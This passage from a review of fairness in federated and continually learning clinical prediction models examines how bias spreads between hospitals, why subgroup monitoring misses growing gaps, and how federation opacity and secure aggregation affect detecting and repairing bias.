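A gap can narrow simply because the model gets worse for the better-served group, as in the Veterans Affairs study, and a penalty on the gap rewards this. In the census experiment, reweighting improved the model for women but made it worse for men. Developers can guard against this by training the model to reduce error for the worst-served group, because harming the other groups does not in itself improve that objective. Such training may still make the model worse for the other groups if doing so improves it for the worst-served one.

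Equalising hospitals can also worsen performance. Ren and colleagues cut Gainesville's data to the size of Jacksonville's, which gave the two hospitals equal weight. Performance declined markedly in Gainesville and improved slightly in Jacksonville, where the AUC for long intensive-care stays rose from 0.87 to 0.89. They advise against such balancing, but they discarded more than half of Gainesville's records, so some of the decline probably came from having less data. A server could change the weights without discarding any records. In the three-hospital example, equal weights would make each patient at the smallest hospital count 16 times as much as one at the largest, and chance patterns in the smallest hospital's 500 cases would also have more influence on the model.

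Some schemes weight hospitals by performance or fairness instead of size. *Federated Learning at the Forefront of Fairness* (Mukhtiar, Mahmood and colleagues, 2026) describes q-FFL, which gives more weight to participants for whom the model has larger errors. This would help a small hospital where the model does badly for most patients, but not a minority group spread thinly across all the hospitals. Another method, FairFed, favours participants whose local fairness measure is close to that of the whole federation. A hospital that treats most of a minority group may have an unusual fairness measure because of this, and FairFed could then reduce its influence further.

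### Models adapted to groups or hospitals

Fairness can improve without reducing performance for any group. *FairFedMed* also trained models on 10,000 chest X-rays from each of two American collections. Its method shares most of the trained parameters but gives each racial group a small set of its own, which the server averages separately. On X-rays from one collection, a standard federated method had an AUC of 0.693 for Black patients and 0.833 for White patients. The *FairFedMed* method raised these to 0.823 and 0.856, which narrowed the difference from 0.140 to 0.033. The two methods also differ in other ways, so the group-specific parameters may not explain the whole improvement.

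This design could address the unequal influence in the three-hospital example. If the server weighted hospitals by their number of minority patients when averaging that group's parameters, the smallest hospital's weight would rise from 5% to 73%. However, the model needs to know each patient's group, and the current version handles only one attribute, such as race or language, at a time. When the researchers replaced each patient's race with the overall racial mix in the eye-scan model, the overall AUC fell only from 0.833 to 0.828.

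A hospital could also adapt the shared model to its own patients by training it further on local data. Ren and colleagues suggest this as an alternative to equalising hospitals, and Chang and Shokri suggest personalised models to limit the spread of bias, but neither study tested the idea. It should suit a hospital whose own records would give a fair model. But at the most biased party in the census experiment, local training widened the gap and averaging narrowed it, so local adaptation there might bring back the old bias. It also wouldn't help much at a hospital with only 30 patients from the minority group.

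In the cardiac-arrest study, the researchers combined their fairness penalty with both FedAvg and a personalised method. The personalised version was not consistently fairer.

### From one-off training to continual learning

All these experiments trained a model only once. *Unveiling Group-Specific Distributed Concept Drift* (Salazar, Gama and colleagues, 2024) is the closest test of a federation that keeps learning. The researchers gave ten participants new data in each of ten periods and changed the correct answers for only one group, at different times for different participants. In a set of handwritten digits, for example, the minority group was the images with inverted colours, and the researchers swapped the labels for 0 and 1 only in that group.

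When the minority was a tenth the size of the majority, FedAvg reached an average accuracy of 95%, but accuracy in the worse-served group was 0.84 times that in the other group. The minority's error varied widely from period to period, while the overall error stayed fairly stable.

The researchers' own method, FairFedDrift, keeps several shared models. Each participant checks the error in each group, and if no existing model keeps every group's error close to its previous level, the server starts a new one. Models that perform similarly on each other's data are merged again. FairFedDrift raised the accuracy ratio to 0.92, with an overall accuracy of 94%. The benefit was less clear on census income records, where the ratio of sensitivities was 0.67 with FairFedDrift and 0.72 with an older method that ignores groups, each with a standard deviation of 0.15.

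The experiment shows that a change in one group can open a gap in a federated model that keeps learning. It does not show whether the gap spreads, because the results average participants whose data had changed together with those whose data had not. Swapping labels is also a more abrupt change than most hospitals would see.

*FedMedICL* (Alhamoud, Ghunaim and colleagues, 2024) divided medical images among simulated hospitals, usually ten, and changed the mix of patients by age or skin type over four periods, differently at each hospital. Drawing training cases equally from each diagnosis worked best on five of six datasets. On the sixth, a set of eye images, drawing equally from each patient group worked better.

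Alhamoud and colleagues also simulated the arrival of COVID-19 at five hospitals. By the last period, the disease accounted for about 90% of cases at three hospitals and 50% at the other two. Both balancing methods learned to detect COVID-19 quickly but forgot other diseases, while replay retained them but adapted slowly. Forgetting can therefore occur in a federation as well as in a single hospital. But the study reports accuracy averaged over diagnoses and hospitals, not gaps between patient groups, so it cannot show whether fairness drifted.

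*A Survey on Group Fairness in Federated Learning* (2024) lists fairness under such changes as an open challenge. None of these studies tested whether a gap that opened at one hospital after deployment reached the others. It is reasonable to infer from the census experiment that it would, because a system that keeps learning repeats the same averaging step. The spread could be stronger than in one-off training, because a biased hospital would keep contributing updates for as long as the model was in use. It could also be weaker, if new data from less biased hospitals kept correcting the model.

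The spread of a feedback loop from one hospital to another is also an inference. In the earlier example of label contamination, 10% of patients had a disease, but clinicians who accepted every false alarm recorded it in 28%. Suppose this happens only at the largest of the three hospitals, while clinicians at the other two check every suggestion and keep accurate records. If the model cannot tell the hospitals apart, it will learn a risk of about 0.8 × 28% + 0.2 × 10%, or 24.4%, and predict that risk at all three. The two careful hospitals would then receive more false alarms because of the largest hospital's records, which their own clinicians cannot inspect.

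## Why routine monitoring misses a growing gap

Careful, regular checks can fail to reveal growing bias before it harms many patients. This can happen even at a hospital that trained its model alone and can read every record used to train it.

### Averages over all patients

Suppose a hospital confirms 1,000 cases of a disease each year, 900 in a majority group and 100 in a minority group. The model's sensitivity is 80% in both groups until an update changes it.

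| | Cases | Found before the update | Found after the update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 900 | 720 (80%) | 738 (82%) |
| Minority | 100 | 80 (80%) | 62 (62%) |
| Everyone | 1,000 | 800 (80%) | 800 (80%) |

The model now misses 38 minority patients a year instead of 20, but overall sensitivity hasn't changed. The majority group has nine times as many cases, so a 2-point rise in sensitivity there offsets an 18-point fall in the minority group.

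The two changes don't have to cancel exactly. If sensitivity in the majority stays at 80%, overall sensitivity drops to 78.2%. With 1,000 cases, chance alone can move that figure by 2.5 points in either direction, so the drop would look like ordinary variation.

The hospital would almost certainly detect the fall if it tested the minority's 100 cases separately, but it has to know which group to test. In a census-data example from *Detecting Interpretable Subgroup Drifts* (2024), a change affected only women under 36 who worked in the private sector, about 10% of the population, and overall accuracy barely changed. Comparing women with men would not have helped much. In a hospital where half of all patients are women and a tenth of all patients are in a similar subgroup of women, an 18-point fall in the subgroup lowers the figure for women by only 3.6 points, assuming cases are spread evenly.

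Averages over several diseases can also hide changes. In *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024) studied a model that detects 14 findings on chest X-rays. When they changed the share of patients from each hospital site, scores averaged over the 14 findings changed by less than 3%, while scores for individual findings were more likely to reveal the change.

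Monitoring can also miss deterioration if it tracks the wrong measure. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy* (Guan, Bates and Zhou, 2025) describes a study of seven models for acute kidney injury. Over nine years the models continued to rank patients about equally well, but their calibration deteriorated. A hospital that tracked only the AUC, which measures ranking, would have missed this.

### Too few cases

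Separate figures for each group are useful only if the group has enough cases. A standard formula gives the number of confirmed cases a hospital needs to detect a fall in sensitivity from *p*₀ to *p*₁:

n = (1.96 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁)))² / (p₀ − p₁)²

The value 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5% in a two-sided test, and 0.84 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting a real fall of that size. For a fall from 80% to 70%, the formula gives 137 cases. If 5% of the group's patients have the event, the hospital needs data on about 2,740 patients from the group to get 137 cases. The last column below assumes the hospital sees 400 patients from the group each year.

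| Fall in sensitivity | Confirmed cases needed | Patients needed | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% to 75% | about 530 | about 10,600 | more than 26 years |
| 80% to 70% | 137 | 2,740 | nearly 7 years |
| 80% to 60% | 36 | 720 | less than 2 years |

After one year the hospital would have about 20 cases, and the test would detect a fall in sensitivity to 70% only about one time in nine. By the time the hospital had 137 cases, the model would have missed about 14 more patients than at its original sensitivity.

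These figures are optimistic because the formula assumes the hospital knows the starting sensitivity exactly. If the hospital has to estimate it from a sample, it needs about 290 cases from launch and another 290 from the later period.

False alarms are much easier to monitor. Of the 400 patients, 380 don't have the event, so the hospital could detect a fall in specificity from 80% to 70% in a little over four months. It may notice extra false alarms in a small group years before it notices extra missed cases.

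Continual learning makes the shortage worse. If the developers update the model every month, each version is used on fewer than two of the group's 20 yearly cases, on average. The hospital can combine cases from many versions, but the result describes their average performance, not that of the version in use.

### Outcomes that arrive late or never

Even these calculations assume that the hospital learns every patient's outcome promptly. It can't check a prediction of readmission within 90 days until the 90 days have passed, and if developers update the model monthly, they will have replaced it about three times by then. *Identifying and understanding significant change due to drift when assessing AI models* (Rotalinti, Ordish and colleagues, 2026) reports the views of an expert group that the UK medicines regulator convened. It lists how to detect drift reliably when outcomes are delayed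 or there are few confirmed diagnoses as an open research problem.

Missing outcomes can be more misleading than late ones, because the model may influence which ones are missing. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) analyses decisions where the true outcome is known only for the people a decision-maker accepts. Something similar happens in medicine when doctors order confirmatory tests mainly for patients the model flags. The numbers below are invented.

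| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with the disease | 100 | 100 |
| Flagged, and confirmed by a test | 80 | 60 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 40 |
| of whom doctors later diagnose | 10 | 4 |
| True sensitivity | 80% | 60% |
| Sensitivity according to the records | 80/90 = 89% | 60/64 = 94% |

The model's true sensitivity is 20 points lower for group B, but the records show it as 5 points higher. The calculation leaves out patients whom the model missed and no doctor later diagnosed.

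*Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* considers using a second model to predict the missing outcomes. The result depends on how accurate that model is for untested patients. If developers train it only on tested patients, it may repeat the same error. Testing a random sample of patients, as suggested earlier for retraining, would therefore be safer.

Hospitals sometimes use a substitute for the true outcome. *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, a joint statement by five radiology societies, says that hospitals cannot calculate sensitivity in real time and suggests comparing the model's output with the radiologist's final report. This comparison reveals cases where the two disagree, but not model mistakes that the radiologist has accepted.

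Software that extracts diagnoses from written reports adds its own errors, which may differ between patient groups. Kore and colleagues cite research showing that doctors write more negatively about obese patients, which could make the extracted diagnoses less accurate for them.

Staff can instead confirm outcomes by hand in a small sample, but the sample has to match the current patients. In an example adapted from Kore and colleagues, staff review alerts for 90 men and 10 women each month because 90% of the patients are men. They find 7 false alarms among the men and 2 among the women, or 9% overall. If women later make up 90% of patients, the true share of false alarms rises to about 19%, but a sample with the old proportions still gives 9%. Ten alerts for women each month are also too few to measure the gap in false alarm rates between women and men.

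### Treatment that prevents the predicted event

Successful alerts that look like false alarms, described earlier as a problem for retraining, also distort monitoring. They can create an apparent gap in sensitivity or hide a real one.

Suppose 100 patients in each group would have a complication without treatment, and the model flags 80 of them in both groups. In group A, treatment prevents half of the flagged complications, which leaves 40 flagged and 20 unflagged cases in the records. Measured sensitivity is 40/60, or 67%. In group B, treatment prevents a tenth of the flagged complications, which leaves 72 flagged and 20 unflagged cases and a measured sensitivity of 72/92, or 78%. The model appears to serve group A worse, although its true sensitivity is 80% in both groups and its alerts help group A more.

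Now suppose the model flags only 60 of the 100 patients in group B, and treatment prevents none of their complications. The true gap is 20 points, but the records show 67% for group A and 60% for group B, a gap of only 7 points.

Correcting for an alert's effect on measured performance is difficult because the alert can change several things at once. Rotalinti and colleagues describe how early treatment after a sepsis alert may alter a patient's condition, the tests doctors order, and the relationship between the patient's data and the recorded outcome. Researchers do not yet have a reliable way to work out how much each change contributes to a fall in performance.

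### Missing and wrong records of race

A hospital also has to know which group each patient belongs to. *Bias Delayed is Bias Denied?* (Gosciak, Koenecke and colleagues, 2025) studied 5.3 million adults from more than 1,000 American primary care practices. All of them eventually had a race or ethnicity on record in a shared registry, but the information arrived late for almost three quarters. For more than half, the delay was at least 60 days.

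Patients with late records tended to be older and less healthy, so early comparisons left out many of the sickest patients. Immediately after the first quarter of 2018, only 59% of the patients in that quarter's comparison had a recorded race. An analyst working then would have underestimated by 5.6 percentage points the share of Hispanic patients who had a common diabetes test.

Such errors partly cancel when an analyst subtracts one group's rate from another's. For the diabetes test, the groups' rates were wrong by an average of 4.8 points, but the differences between groups were wrong by only 1.3. But the errors did not always cancel. In Arkansas, the early data showed almost no difference in hypertension between Hispanic patients and Asian and Pacific Islander patients, while the data available three years later showed a difference of more than 5 points for the same quarter.

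Gosciak and colleagues measured differences in health and care, not in a model's errors, but checking a model by race requires the same information. They also measured delays up to when data reached the registry, so a practice that examines its own records might wait less. Estimating race from patients' names and addresses identified Hispanic patients well (AUC 0.94) but American Indian and Alaska Native patients poorly (0.68), and it did not significantly reduce the errors across all the outcomes.

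The race in a patient's record may also be wrong. *Error Rates in Race and Ethnicity Designation Across Large Pediatric Health Systems* (Freed, Bogan and colleagues, 2024) compared three health systems' records of 4,333 children in Michigan with what their parents reported. Among children whose parents described them as Black, the systems had recorded 71%, 90% and 91% as Black. The lowest figure is close to the 70.9% for Black patients that *Knowledge Architecture for Race and Ethnic Group Defining in Learning Health Systems* cites from earlier research.

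These omissions reduce the number of patients who can be identified in an already small group. If the hospital in the sample-size example recorded the right group for only 71% of the patients, it would need nearly ten years instead of seven to collect 137 identifiable cases. The comparison would also be biased if the model performed differently for the patients whom the records left out.

Records can also assign people to a group they don't belong to. Rusk, Chamberlain and colleagues (2025), in *Racial Misclassification of American Indian and Alaska Native People*, checked 1,271 people in Minnesota with at least one record describing them as American Indian or Alaska Native. They found that 225 (17.7%) were misclassified, many of whom needed interpreters for South or Southeast Asian languages. Depending on the year, between 8% and 23% of the misclassified people smoked, compared with 39%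 to 47% of those correctly classified. Including the misclassified people would therefore have made smoking look less common in the group than it was.

Misrecorded group membership can also make a fairness gap look smaller than it is. Suppose a model's sensitivity is 82% for the majority and 62% for a minority, but a fifth of the cases recorded as minority are from majority patients. Measured sensitivity for the minority is then 66%, and the gap appears to be 16 percentage points instead of 20.

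Some hospitals don't record the demographic data needed to compare groups of patients. Kore and colleagues could not compare patients by race because the Canadian hospital system they studied doesn't record race. Dombrowski, Prenner and Kainz (2024) note in *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* that many collections of medical images lack enough social and demographic information for a thorough check for bias.

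### Monitoring inputs without outcomes

Because outcomes arrive slowly, some researchers monitor the model's input data. The usual method compares data from recent and earlier patients and raises an alarm if they differ by more than chance would explain. It doesn't require diagnoses, so a hospital can run it as soon as it has enough new patients.

Kore and colleagues tested this approach on 239,235 chest X-rays taken between 2016 and 2020 at Trillium Health Partners, near Toronto. A neural network compressed each image into 512 numbers, which the researchers combined with the model's 14 predicted probabilities, one for each finding. They measured the distance between the earlier and later sets and estimated how often a random split of the same images would produce a distance at least as large.

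The method detected the arrival of COVID-19 after a delay. The model's average AUC across the 14 findings stayed fairly stable throughout, so a hospital that tracked only this average would not have noticed that its patients had changed.

The researchers also created artificial changes by replacing part of the later set with patients of one kind. With 4,000 images in each set, the method detected the change when patients aged 18 to 35 replaced 5% of the set, but patients over 65 had to replace 30%. This may be partly because young patients were rare. The 5% replacement nearly doubled their share, from 6% to about 11%, while the 30% replacement raised the share of older patients from 62% to about 73%. Rarity can't be the whole explanation, because the method detected added inpatients more easily than added outpatients, even though inpatients were more common.

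Kore and colleagues say these differences hint at inequity in the detectors themselves. A hospital that relies on such a method could detect a change among its younger patients but miss a similar one among its older patients. Small hospitals face a further problem because, with 500 images in each set, the method did not detect an increase in male patients even when the researchers replaced half of the later set with images from men.

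Even perfect detection of changes in a model's inputs would not show whether a fairness gap had opened, because the model's performance in a group also depends on its parameters and on how patients' data relate to the outcome.

An alarm can go off even when fairness hasn't changed. If the number of young patients doubles and the model is equally sensitive at every age, the inputs change but the gap between age groups does not. Guan and colleagues also note that not every shift in the data lowers performance.

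A gap can also open without triggering an alarm. In the earlier example, a new drug reached group A first and lowered group A's risk while every input stayed the same. An update can have the same effect because it changes the model but not the patients. This matters most for continual learning, where a hospital could receive a less fair model every month without any change in its patients' data.

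Monitoring the model's predictions for each group would reveal some of these updates. For example, a hospital might notice that the model now flags 7% of group B instead of 10%. Without outcome data, the hospital can't tell whether the model is raising fewer false alarms or missing more sick patients.

Input monitoring is still useful for prompting hospitals to re-evaluate a model's performance, which Kore and colleagues and Dombrowski and colleagues recommend after a change is detected. To check fairness during that re-evaluation, the hospital still needs enough confirmed cases and reliable records of which group each patient belongs to.

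### What hospitals check in practice

Many American hospitals report that they check for bias. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) analysed a national survey in which 71% of hospitals said they used predictive AI within their electronic records in 2024. The figures below are for those hospitals.

| Type of check | All or most models | Some or few models | Any models |
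|---|---|---|---|
| Bias, 2023 | 44% | 29% | 73% |
| Bias, 2024 | 57% | 17% | 74% |
| Evaluation after a model enters use, 2024 | 58% | 20% | 79% |

The share of hospitals that checked any model for bias hardly changed, but more of them checked most of their models. According to a University of Minnesota summary of another analysis of the 2023 survey, only 44% of hospitals evaluated their models for bias. That figure matches the share that checked all or most models, so the two analyses probably counted different things.

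These figures do not show how many hospitals could detect a growing gap. The survey results list bias checks separately from evaluation after a model enters use, so a hospital that checked for bias once before launch and later monitored only accuracy could appear in both rows. In 2024, 21% of hospitals said they didn't know whether anyone had evaluated their models for bias. The answers are also self-reported, usually by the chief information officer, and about half of hospitals did not respond.

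Small, rural and independent hospitals were less likely to report checking for bias locally. They also tend to have the fewest cases from any one group, and may have to rely on the company that supplied the model, which may not publish results by group. In 2024, 80% of hospitals with predictive AI used models from the developer of their electronic records. *Validation of a Proprietary Deterioration Index Model and Performance in Hospitalized Adults* examined a model from Epic that hundreds of hospitals had adopted since 2017 to identify patients whose condition might worsen. Epic did not report the model's performance by race, ethnicity, age or sex, so the researchers tested it for bias at eight hospitals in the American Midwest.

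Published accounts of monitoring systems in routine use are also scarce. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* refers to only a small number of recent reports.

CHARTwatch, the Toronto model that predicts deterioration on medical wards, is one of the few deployed models that researchers have examined by patient group. They compared its performance by age, sex, homelessness and type of neighbourhood. Its sensitivity was broadly similar across the groups, but its specificity was lower for the oldest patients, who therefore had more false alarms.

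The evaluation also found that after the alerts began, new orders recording whether staff should attempt resuscitation rose from 2.7% to 27.5% among homeless patients, with no significant change among other patients. The increase may reflect better planning for patients whose wishes staff had previously failed to record. It could also complicate later checks, because CHARTwatch predicts death or transfer to intensive care, and these orders can influence transfers.

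The Toronto researchers compared groups but did not track whether the gaps between them grew. They had too few deaths and transfers to study combined groups such as older homeless women. They also lacked reliable records of race, so they used the share of racialised residents and newcomers in each patient's neighbourhood instead. This comparison would not reveal whether the model missed more Black patients than White patients in the same neighbourhood.

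## Does federation hide bias? The argument and its premises

A hospital can miss a growing gap because it has too few cases, late outcomes or unreliable records of race. Hatherley and colleagues argue that federation makes late detection more likely. They devote only two sentences to bias that develops after deployment, so the premises below are a reconstruction of their reasoning.

1. A model that keeps learning can become biased while doctors are using it.
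2. To find the bias in time, someone must be able to examine the data behind the model.
3. In a federation, no one can examine all of that data.
4. The bias may therefore seriously harm patients before anyone detects it.

The conclusion follows if premise 2 is true as written, but that premise is false. Hatherley and colleagues write only that such bias may escape detection "particularly due to federation opacity", which suggests the weaker premise that hospitals without the data will find the bias later or less often. Whether this weaker premise is true depends on what hospitals could learn from each other's data that they cannot learn from their own.

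The peer-reviewed version of the paper, *Federation Opacity and the Promise of Federated Learning in Healthcare* (Hatherley, Søgaard and colleagues, 2026), has a different emphasis. Its abstract lists unfairness between institutions, weak accountability and deliberately corrupted data as the main problems and does not mention continual learning.

### Federation opacity, inference opacity and update opacity

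Federation opacity concerns the data. Each hospital can inspect and correct its own records, but the developers cannot inspect any hospital's records, and no one can inspect all of them.

Inference opacity means that even experts cannot say why a model gives a certain output for a certain patient. Hatherley and colleagues call a system with both problems a double black box.

*A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (Hatherley, 2025) defines update opacity as the inability of experts to explain why a model's output for the same inputs differs from an earlier version's. Suppose a model predicts a 12% risk of sepsis for a patient in March. In April, after an update, it predicts 22% for a patient with identical data. The doctor cannot explain the 22% (inference opacity) or the rise from 12% (update opacity), and no one can look through all the cases that caused the rise (federation opacity).

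A hospital that retrains its own neural network can look up all those cases and still be unable to explain either prediction. If ten hospitals jointly trained a simple score with five inputs, anyone could compare the old and new versions and see that a raised heart rate now counted for twice as much, but no one could examine all the patients whose data caused the change.

Hatherley also describes training opacity, which means that experts cannot say how a network's training data produced its parameters. Even training on the same cases in a different order can result in a substantially different model. A developer with every record could therefore still fail to predict which patients the model would perform poorly for.

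Update opacity can delay the detection of bias even at a single hospital. Doctors learn from experience when to rely on a model, and an update can make that experience misleading. Hatherley warns that they may accept a new output because it comes from the latest version. If an update wrongly lowered the predicted risk for one group, doctors might mistake the change for a correction. *Update Opacity* (2026) adds that the problem depends on what each user can find out, so a developer might understand a change that a doctor cannot.

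As one remedy, Hatherley considers limiting how often an update breaks a prediction that used to be right. The compatibility score is the share of cases the old version got right that the new version also gets right. In the previous section's first example, an update lowered the number of minority cases found from 80 to 62. Suppose those 62 were all among the original 80, and the new version still finds all 720 majority cases the old one found. The score is then 98% (782 of 800) among all patients with the disease, but 78% (62 of 80) among minority patients with the disease. A hospital would have to calculate the score separately for each group to notice the loss.

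### What each party can see

*Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (2019) lists what different parties to a federation can inspect. The table below adapts the list to hospitals and adds a regulator. Secure aggregation is a cryptographic method that gives the server the sum of the hospitals' updates without revealing any individual update.

| | Without secure aggregation | With secure aggregation |
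|---|---|---|
| Hospital | Its own records and updates, and each shared model it receives | The same |
| Server | Each hospital's updates, and the shared model | The sum of the updates, and the shared model |
| Developer | The shared model, and whatever else the server releases | The same, but the server has no individual updates to release |
| Regulator | Whatever the manufacturer or the hospitals submit | The same, but without individual updates from the server |

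A developer that runs the server has access to everything the server receives. Regulators depend heavily on manufacturers, and Hatherley and Sparrow (2023) note in *Diachronic and synchronic variation in the performance of adaptive machine learning systems* that an FDA proposal even suggested manufacturers could monitor their own adaptive models. In a federation, the manufacturer may not have the figures it needs to do this.

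Federation hides patient records from everyone but the hospitals, with or without secure aggregation. Secure aggregation also hides the individual updates, and those updates can help trace bias. In the census experiment, Chang and Shokri identified the parties spreading bias by leaving each party's update out of the average in turn.

Hospitals have a good reason to hide their updates, because an update can reveal something about the patients whose data produced it. *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data* (Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a phone keyboard model with a separate parameter for each word. A parameter changes only if the user has typed that word, so the update reveals which words the user has typed. Similarly, if a medical model had a parameter for a rare diagnosis, a change in that parameter could reveal that a hospital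 had treated someone with the disease.

### How masks cancel in the sum

In the simplest method that Bonawitz and colleagues describe, each pair of participants agrees on a random number, called a mask. One participant adds the mask to its update and the other subtracts it from its own, so the masks cancel when the server sums the updates.

Suppose hospitals A and B each send a whole-number update to one parameter. All arithmetic wraps around at 1,000, as a clock wraps around at 12, so −375 becomes 625 and 1,080 becomes 80. Hospital A adds the mask and hospital B subtracts it. The table shows two situations.

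| | B causes most of the change | A causes most of the change |
|---|---|---|
| A's update | 5 | 75 |
| B's update | 75 | 5 |
| Mask | 450 | 380 |
| A sends | 455 | 455 |
| B sends | 625 | 625 |
| Sum | 80 | 80 |

The server receives the same messages in both situations. Because every mask is equally likely, the messages don't reveal which hospital caused the change. If raising this parameter makes the model miss more women with the disease, the people running the server can see that the parameter rose by 80 but not which hospital to ask.

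With only two hospitals, the method hides each hospital's update from the server but not from the other hospital. Hospital A can work out the sum of the updates from the new shared model, then subtract its own to find Hospital B's. With three or more hospitals, each can calculate only the combined update of the others, so a hospital can rule itself out as the main cause of a change but cannot tell which of the others was responsible.

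Real updates contain many parameters, and the hospitals first convert each parameter to a whole number. For federated averaging, each hospital multiplies its update by its number of cases, then masks both the result and the number of cases. The server needs only the totals of these two values across hospitals, so it does not need to know each hospital's weight. The full method also works if up to a third of the participants drop out. Each participant gives the others encrypted pieces of its secrets, and with enough of these pieces, the server can remove the masks that no longer cancel.

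*Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning on Clinical EEG Data* (Rajabi and Toorani, 2026) applies this kind of method to recordings of the brain's electrical activity, in simulated federations of 10, 40 and 70 institutions. In some versions, a separate notary helps the institutions check that the server added their updates correctly. This check cannot show whether the updates came from good data, and Rajabi and Toorani do not claim to protect against malicious institutions or corrupted training data.

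A server can sometimes trace a fault to one hospital despite secure aggregation. If it learns the sum of ten hospitals' updates and the sum without one of them, it can subtract to find that hospital's update. *FedAttr* (2026) uses sums over different subsets to investigate which participants trained a language model on watermarked documents. But the more precisely such a method traces a fault to one hospital, the more it reveals about that hospital's data.

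*VeilFL* (2026) proposes a compromise in which each participant stays anonymous until a public log records a set number of faults by that participant. A fault is a failed check on the size of an update. A hospital with biased records could send updates of ordinary size and never fail the check.

Removing the server does not solve the problem either. In swarm learning, the participants take turns combining the updates and keep a shared log of who sent what. Bak, Warnat-Herresthal and colleagues (2026) accept in *Does Swarm Learning Solve Federation Opacity?* that this log does not show how good the updates or the underlying data were. All but one of these researchers take part in a swarm learning project, so they have no obvious reason to understate what the method can do.

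### Can hospitals find bias without the training data?

The evidence for premise 1 is good. Gaps changed in the Veterans Affairs study even though the models were locked, and an update made a model worse for one group in several experiments. Hatherley and Sparrow describe a model for predicting deaths from pneumonia that learned to rate patients with asthma as low-risk because of a true but misleading pattern in its training data. They warn that a model that keeps learning could pick up such an error after deployment. How often this would happen in a working federation is unknown.

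Premise 2 is much weaker, because hospitals can measure bias from a model's outputs. To calculate a gap in sensitivity, a hospital needs predictions, outcomes and group membership for its current patients, but not the model's training data.

Hatherley and colleagues mainly describe bias in datasets. They point out that developers cannot see whether the combined data include too few patients from some groups or too few with a rare disease. Such a shortage would be a reason to suspect that the model is biased, but would not prove it. Balanced data do not guarantee a fair model either. In the skin-image experiment by Bayasi and colleagues, a network stayed biased after further training on a balanced set, so an auditor who looked only at the newest data would have found nothing wrong.

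A tester can find some errors without patient data. In the pneumonia example, the tester would only need to submit two invented patients, identical except that one had asthma, and check whether the model gave that patient a lower risk. *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (2026) describes a blinded test of this approach. Researchers planted flaws in clinical models and asked GPT-6 Astra to find them using only the models' predictions for patients it had made up. This approach can reveal a strange rule, but it cannot measure how many sick people a model misses, because invented patients have no real outcomes.

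Premise 3 is true of patient records, but not of all information about them. Hatherley and colleagues claim that studies of federated models in health care cannot provide any information about the training data. That is too strong, because each hospital can count its patients by age, sex, race and diagnosis and publish the totals, if it takes care with very small counts. These totals would show whether a group was under-represented.

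Bak and colleagues suggest that federation may even help to detect bias, because the people who collected the data stay involved in checking it. Hospital staff may know that a clinic has closed or that a laboratory has changed a test, which a distant developer could easily miss. But they can check only their own hospital's data. If two hospitals record the same disease differently, each may find its own records consistent and miss the difference.

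Developers of centrally trained models often lack data from after deployment too. They can inspect the records they used to train a locked model, but they may never receive the records of the patients hospitals later use it on. Central training has a clearer advantage when a model keeps learning, because the developer then has to collect new records and can use them to compare patient groups across all the hospitals. Federation removes this advantage only where the hospitals could have pooled their records. If the law prevents pooling, the alternative to federation is for each hospital to train its own model, and then no one can examine all the hospitals' records either.

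### A biased algorithm outside a federation

The American algorithm that used cost as a stand-in for health needs shows that bias can go undetected without federation. Health systems used its scores to choose patients for extra care. Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues reported in 2019 that, at the same score, Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients. They estimated that correcting the disparity would raise the share of Black patients among those selected from 17.7% to 46.5%.

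The researchers found the bias by comparing patients' scores with their health records at one large hospital. The manufacturer then repeated the analysis on its own national data, covering about 3.7 million patients, and confirmed the result. So the company had access to data that could reveal the bias, but outside researchers reported it. The missing step was comparing the scores with a measure of health instead of cost.

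This case counts against the strong version of premise 2, although the bias was there from the start. To explain the bias, the researchers needed to know which outcome the algorithm predicted, and a federation can publish that without revealing any patient's record.

### What federation still takes away

Each hospital can check its own patients, but it may have too few cases to learn much. In the previous section's example, a hospital needed nearly seven years to collect enough cases from a small group. Ten such hospitals together would need about eight months.

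Local checks can also miss a gap between groups across the whole federation. If the model performs badly for everyone at a hospital that treats most of a minority group, that hospital may find no difference between its own groups. To detect either problem, the hospitals need to combine their test results, but they don't need to inspect the training data or pool patient records.

Finding the cause of a gap is harder. Suppose the model misses more women with pneumonia at every hospital after an update. One hospital may have started to record fewer cases in women, or staff there may have labelled X-rays less carefully. Hatherley and colleagues point out that a first-year resident might label the images at one hospital while several experienced doctors agree on the labels at another. With pooled data, the same doctors could re-read a sample from every hospital. Developers could also estimate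 which training cases most influenced a prediction. Hatherley and colleagues say federation rules out the methods used to do this.

A federation that doesn't know the cause of a bias can still limit the harm by going back to an earlier version of the model. But if the faulty data are still at one of the hospitals, the next round of training may bring the bias back. Hatherley and colleagues warn that if no one can trace a fault, the developers may have to withdraw the model from every hospital and redesign it, which could interrupt patients' care. Federation opacity is therefore a stronger reason to doubt that hospitals can repair a biased model than to doubt that they can detect one.

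### Versions adapted to each hospital

Checking for bias becomes harder when hospitals use different versions of a model. Hatherley and Sparrow use the term "synchronic variation" for differences between copies in use at the same time, as distinct from changes in a model over time. These differences develop when each hospital's copy learns from that hospital's own patients. Two patients with identical data may then get different predictions on the same day at different hospitals, and one copy may become biased against a group that the others serve well.

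Hatherley and Sparrow suggest that regulators would have to monitor every copy. If 20 hospitals each updated their own version monthly, regulators would have 240 versions to check in a year, compared with 12 for a shared model. The hospitals also could not simply pool their cases to reach a reliable result sooner, because each hospital's cases would be evidence about only its own version.

Federated learning can avoid this problem by giving every hospital the same model. Hatherley and Sparrow say this is an option in some cases, but that the infrastructure may be too expensive for many hospitals. Where hospitals can afford it, federation can make a model easier to test, although it also makes the data harder to inspect. Neither personalised federated learning nor vertical federation offers this benefit. In a vertical federation, institutions such as a hospital and an insurer hold different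 information about the same patients, and each receives its own model.

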